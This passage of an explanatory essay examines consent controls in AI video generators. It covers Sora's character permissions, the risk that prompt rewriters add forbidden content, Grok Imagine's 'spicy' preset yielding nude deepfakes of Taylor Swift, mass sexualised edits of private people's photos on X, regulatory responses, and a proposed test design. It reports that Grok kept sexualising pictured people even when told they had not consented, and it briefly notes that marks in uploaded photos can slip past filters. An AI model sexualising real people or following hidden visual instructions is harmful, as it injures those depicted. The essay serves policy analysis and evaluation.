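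The rates combine several kinds of harm, so they do not measure how often visual instructions lead to misuse of a likeness. But a photo of a private person with a mark on it could easily pass a name check and a celebrity filter. A provider whose generator follows such marks should check uploads for instructions as well as for unsafe content.

Better detection cannot establish consent. Suppose Dana uploads a photo of herself with a harmless prompt, and a stranger uploads the same photo with the same prompt. A check that examines only the photo and the text has to treat both requests the same, although Dana consented only to the first. To distinguish them, the service needs to know who is asking and what Dana has allowed.

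### How Sora handled consent

Sora's "characters" feature, originally called cameos, provided that information. Someone who wanted to appear in videos let the service capture their appearance and voice, then chose who could use them. OpenAI's *Characters* lists four options: only the person themselves, people they approve, mutual followers or everyone. The person could also add instructions, such as never to show them in violent or political content.

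These limits became more detailed over time. At launch, OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) gave the example of a preference that a character always wear a fedora. By March 2026, OpenAI also offered a stricter setting that restricted major changes to a person's appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. This was useful because someone who lets friends put them in a video has not agreed to everything the friends might think of.

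A prompt rewriter can undermine such limits if the service checks them too early. Suppose Dana has excluded political content, and a friend requests a video of her in a town square. The request complies with her limits, but the rewriter might add campaign posters to the square. To respect Dana's choice, the service has to apply her limits to the rewritten prompt or the finished video.

People could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see, delete or report any video that included their character, even other users' drafts. None of these steps could retrieve a copy that someone had already downloaded.

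The consent check was much weaker for ordinary photos. OpenAI had only the uploader's word that the people pictured had agreed, and those people might never find out about the video. To partly compensate, OpenAI applied stricter content rules to these videos than to videos with characters, and always added a watermark when users shared them.

It is hard to tell how well the consent controls worked. OpenAI's published safety tests for Sora 2 cover sexual content with a real person's likeness, but they have no category for harmless videos of real people made without their permission. Outsiders can no longer test the app, and according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the API was due to close on September 24.

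### People outside the consent system

Dead people cannot enrol in these checks. At launch, Sora blocked public figures who had not opted in but allowed historical figures, and some users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr. In October 2025, OpenAI paused depictions of King at his estate's request and said that representatives of other deceased figures could ask it to exclude them too. Living people, by contrast, had to opt in before anyone could use their likeness. An estate with lawyers can manage an opt-out, but a family whose late grandmother appears in a stranger's video may not know that they can ask for one.

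Living people also appeared without permission. The actor Bryan Cranston found that Sora users had reproduced his voice and likeness although he had not opted in, and he reported it to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. That October, OpenAI expressed regret in a joint statement with Cranston, the union and talent agencies, and said it had strengthened its safeguards for people who had not opted in.

Cranston's case shows that consent controls still need recognition filters. Sora's rule required his consent, but the service could enforce it only if it recognised him in a prompt or a video. A permission system works well for people who join it, but to protect everyone else it depends on the same name and face filters it is supposed to improve on.

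A provider can collect reference pictures of well-known actors, but it has none of private people such as the postman in Port Ellery. It could build a database of everyone's faces, but that would be a serious invasion of privacy. It could instead reject every realistic face whose owner hasn't enrolled, which is close to Sora's original rule for uploads, or blur all faces, as Cosmos does. Both approaches prevent many legitimate videos, and rejecting uploads doesn't protect people whom a user or rewriter identifies by description.

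### What happened with Grok

xAI's image and video tool, Grok Imagine, had a preset called "spicy" when it launched in August 2025. In The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025), a reporter described asking for pictures of Swift celebrating at the Coachella festival. The tool offered more than 30. The reporter chose one in which she was clothed, selected the preset and received a partly nude video, without having asked for nudity in words.

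The tool had some limits. Direct requests for nude pictures produced blank squares, and when the reporter applied the preset to images of children, it added only ordinary movement. xAI's policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. But the service accepted a celebrity's name and then offered a sexual preset for the resulting picture. Checking only the user's words could not have caught this, because the sexual instruction came from xAI's menu. The service needed to check whether a picture showed a real person before animating it.

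A few months later, in late 2025 and early 2026, private people became targets on a large scale when users of the social network X asked Grok to undress or sexualise people in photos. Many of these were ordinary pictures people had posted online, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of sexual abuse images of children at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate. These cases mostly involved still images, but they show what can happen when a service lets anyone edit a stranger's photo.

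The British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation of X on January 12. Two days later, xAI restricted image editing for all Grok users, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). Ofcom welcomed the change but kept the investigation open.

The restrictions do not seem to have been enough. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation that found Grok was still sexualising people in pictures, even when users told it that the subjects had not consented.

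Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) had not reached a finding as of its latest update on October 14. Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content after X fixed a separate problem with age checks on pornography. It planned another update before the end of the year. If Ofcom finds a violation, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

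The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer while regulators have not yet enforced the existing ones. X had not assessed Grok in any of the three annual risk reports it had filed under the Digital Services Act. In one of them, it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

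None of these accounts shows that a prompt rewriter was involved. xAI did use one in at least some of its products. According to a copy of its 2025 documentation on Apidog, a chat model revises prompts before they go to the image generator. A code library on Docs.rs describes the revised prompt similarly. fal's *Xai Grok Imagine Image API* also lists a field for the enhanced prompt, though it is empty in both examples. But these pages cover the interface for outside developers, whereas The Verge's reporter used an iPhone app and the users in January asked Grok on X. A rewriter may have made the results worse, but the uploaded photos, the preset and the weak checks are enough to explain what happened.

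### Why removal comes too late

In the US, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate images, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026, the law has also required platforms that host users' posts to remove such images and videos within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or their representative. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rules.

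This gives victims a right they can use without suing anyone, but they have to find the video first. Other people may watch and download it in the meantime, and cropping or re-editing a copy can make it harder to match. The duty also doesn't stop the generator from producing another version within minutes, so someone who appears in hundreds of fakes could spend weeks on requests while users keep making more.

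The law covers only intimate images, so it would not apply to the fake video of the sleeping colleague or to a fabricated speech, although someone could lose a job over either.

Britain is moving towards earlier intervention. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading. These measures could limit how many people see a fake, but only checks during generation can stop someone from making the video and keeping a copy.

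### How to test consent controls

Whether consent controls protect people better than name and face filters depends largely on how many people enrol. Let e be the share of targeted people who have enrolled, a the share of unauthorised videos that the service stops for them, and b the share it stops for everyone else. The overall share stopped is

$$e\,a + (1 - e)\,b$$

Consent controls that work very well for people who enrol may still do little for the public as a whole if few people enrol. As an illustration, suppose that filters alone stop 60% of unauthorised videos and that consent controls raise this to 99% for enrolled people. The overall share stopped would be about 62% if 5% of targeted people had enrolled, and almost 80% if half had.

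Researchers could measure a and b without making anything harmful. They would recruit volunteers who agree to appear in everyday scenes, such as making soup, and enrol a random half of them in the consent system. Random selection matters because people who choose to enrol may be better known, and so easier for a filter to recognise, than people who don't.

Testers would then try to make videos of every volunteer, some with permission and some without. They should use names, descriptions, photos, voices and context, and run each request with the rewriter on and off. They should send the same requests through a service with only name and face filters, one with only consent controls, and one with both.

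People who know the volunteers should judge the results, because a colleague may recognise a volunteer's voice or dog, which face-matching software would ignore. They should also watch some videos of invented people, to measure how often they mistakenly recognise someone. The researchers would count the unauthorised videos that identify a volunteer and the authorised ones that the service blocks. They should repeat some requests after volunteers withdraw permission, to measure how quickly the withdrawal takes effect.

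The test would have to be fairly large. If 300 independent unauthorised attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 1%. Ten attempts on each of 30 volunteers would be weaker evidence than one attempt on each of 300, because attempts on the same person may not be independent.

Consent controls should do well for the half of the volunteers who enrolled, partly because a plain face filter may stop people from using even their own likeness. The results for the half who did not enrol matter more. If acquaintances recognise them as often as with filters alone, consent controls protect only the people who sign up. If recognition is less frequent, the service may be rejecting every unfamiliar face, and the number of authorised videos it blocks would show how much that protection restricts legitimate use.
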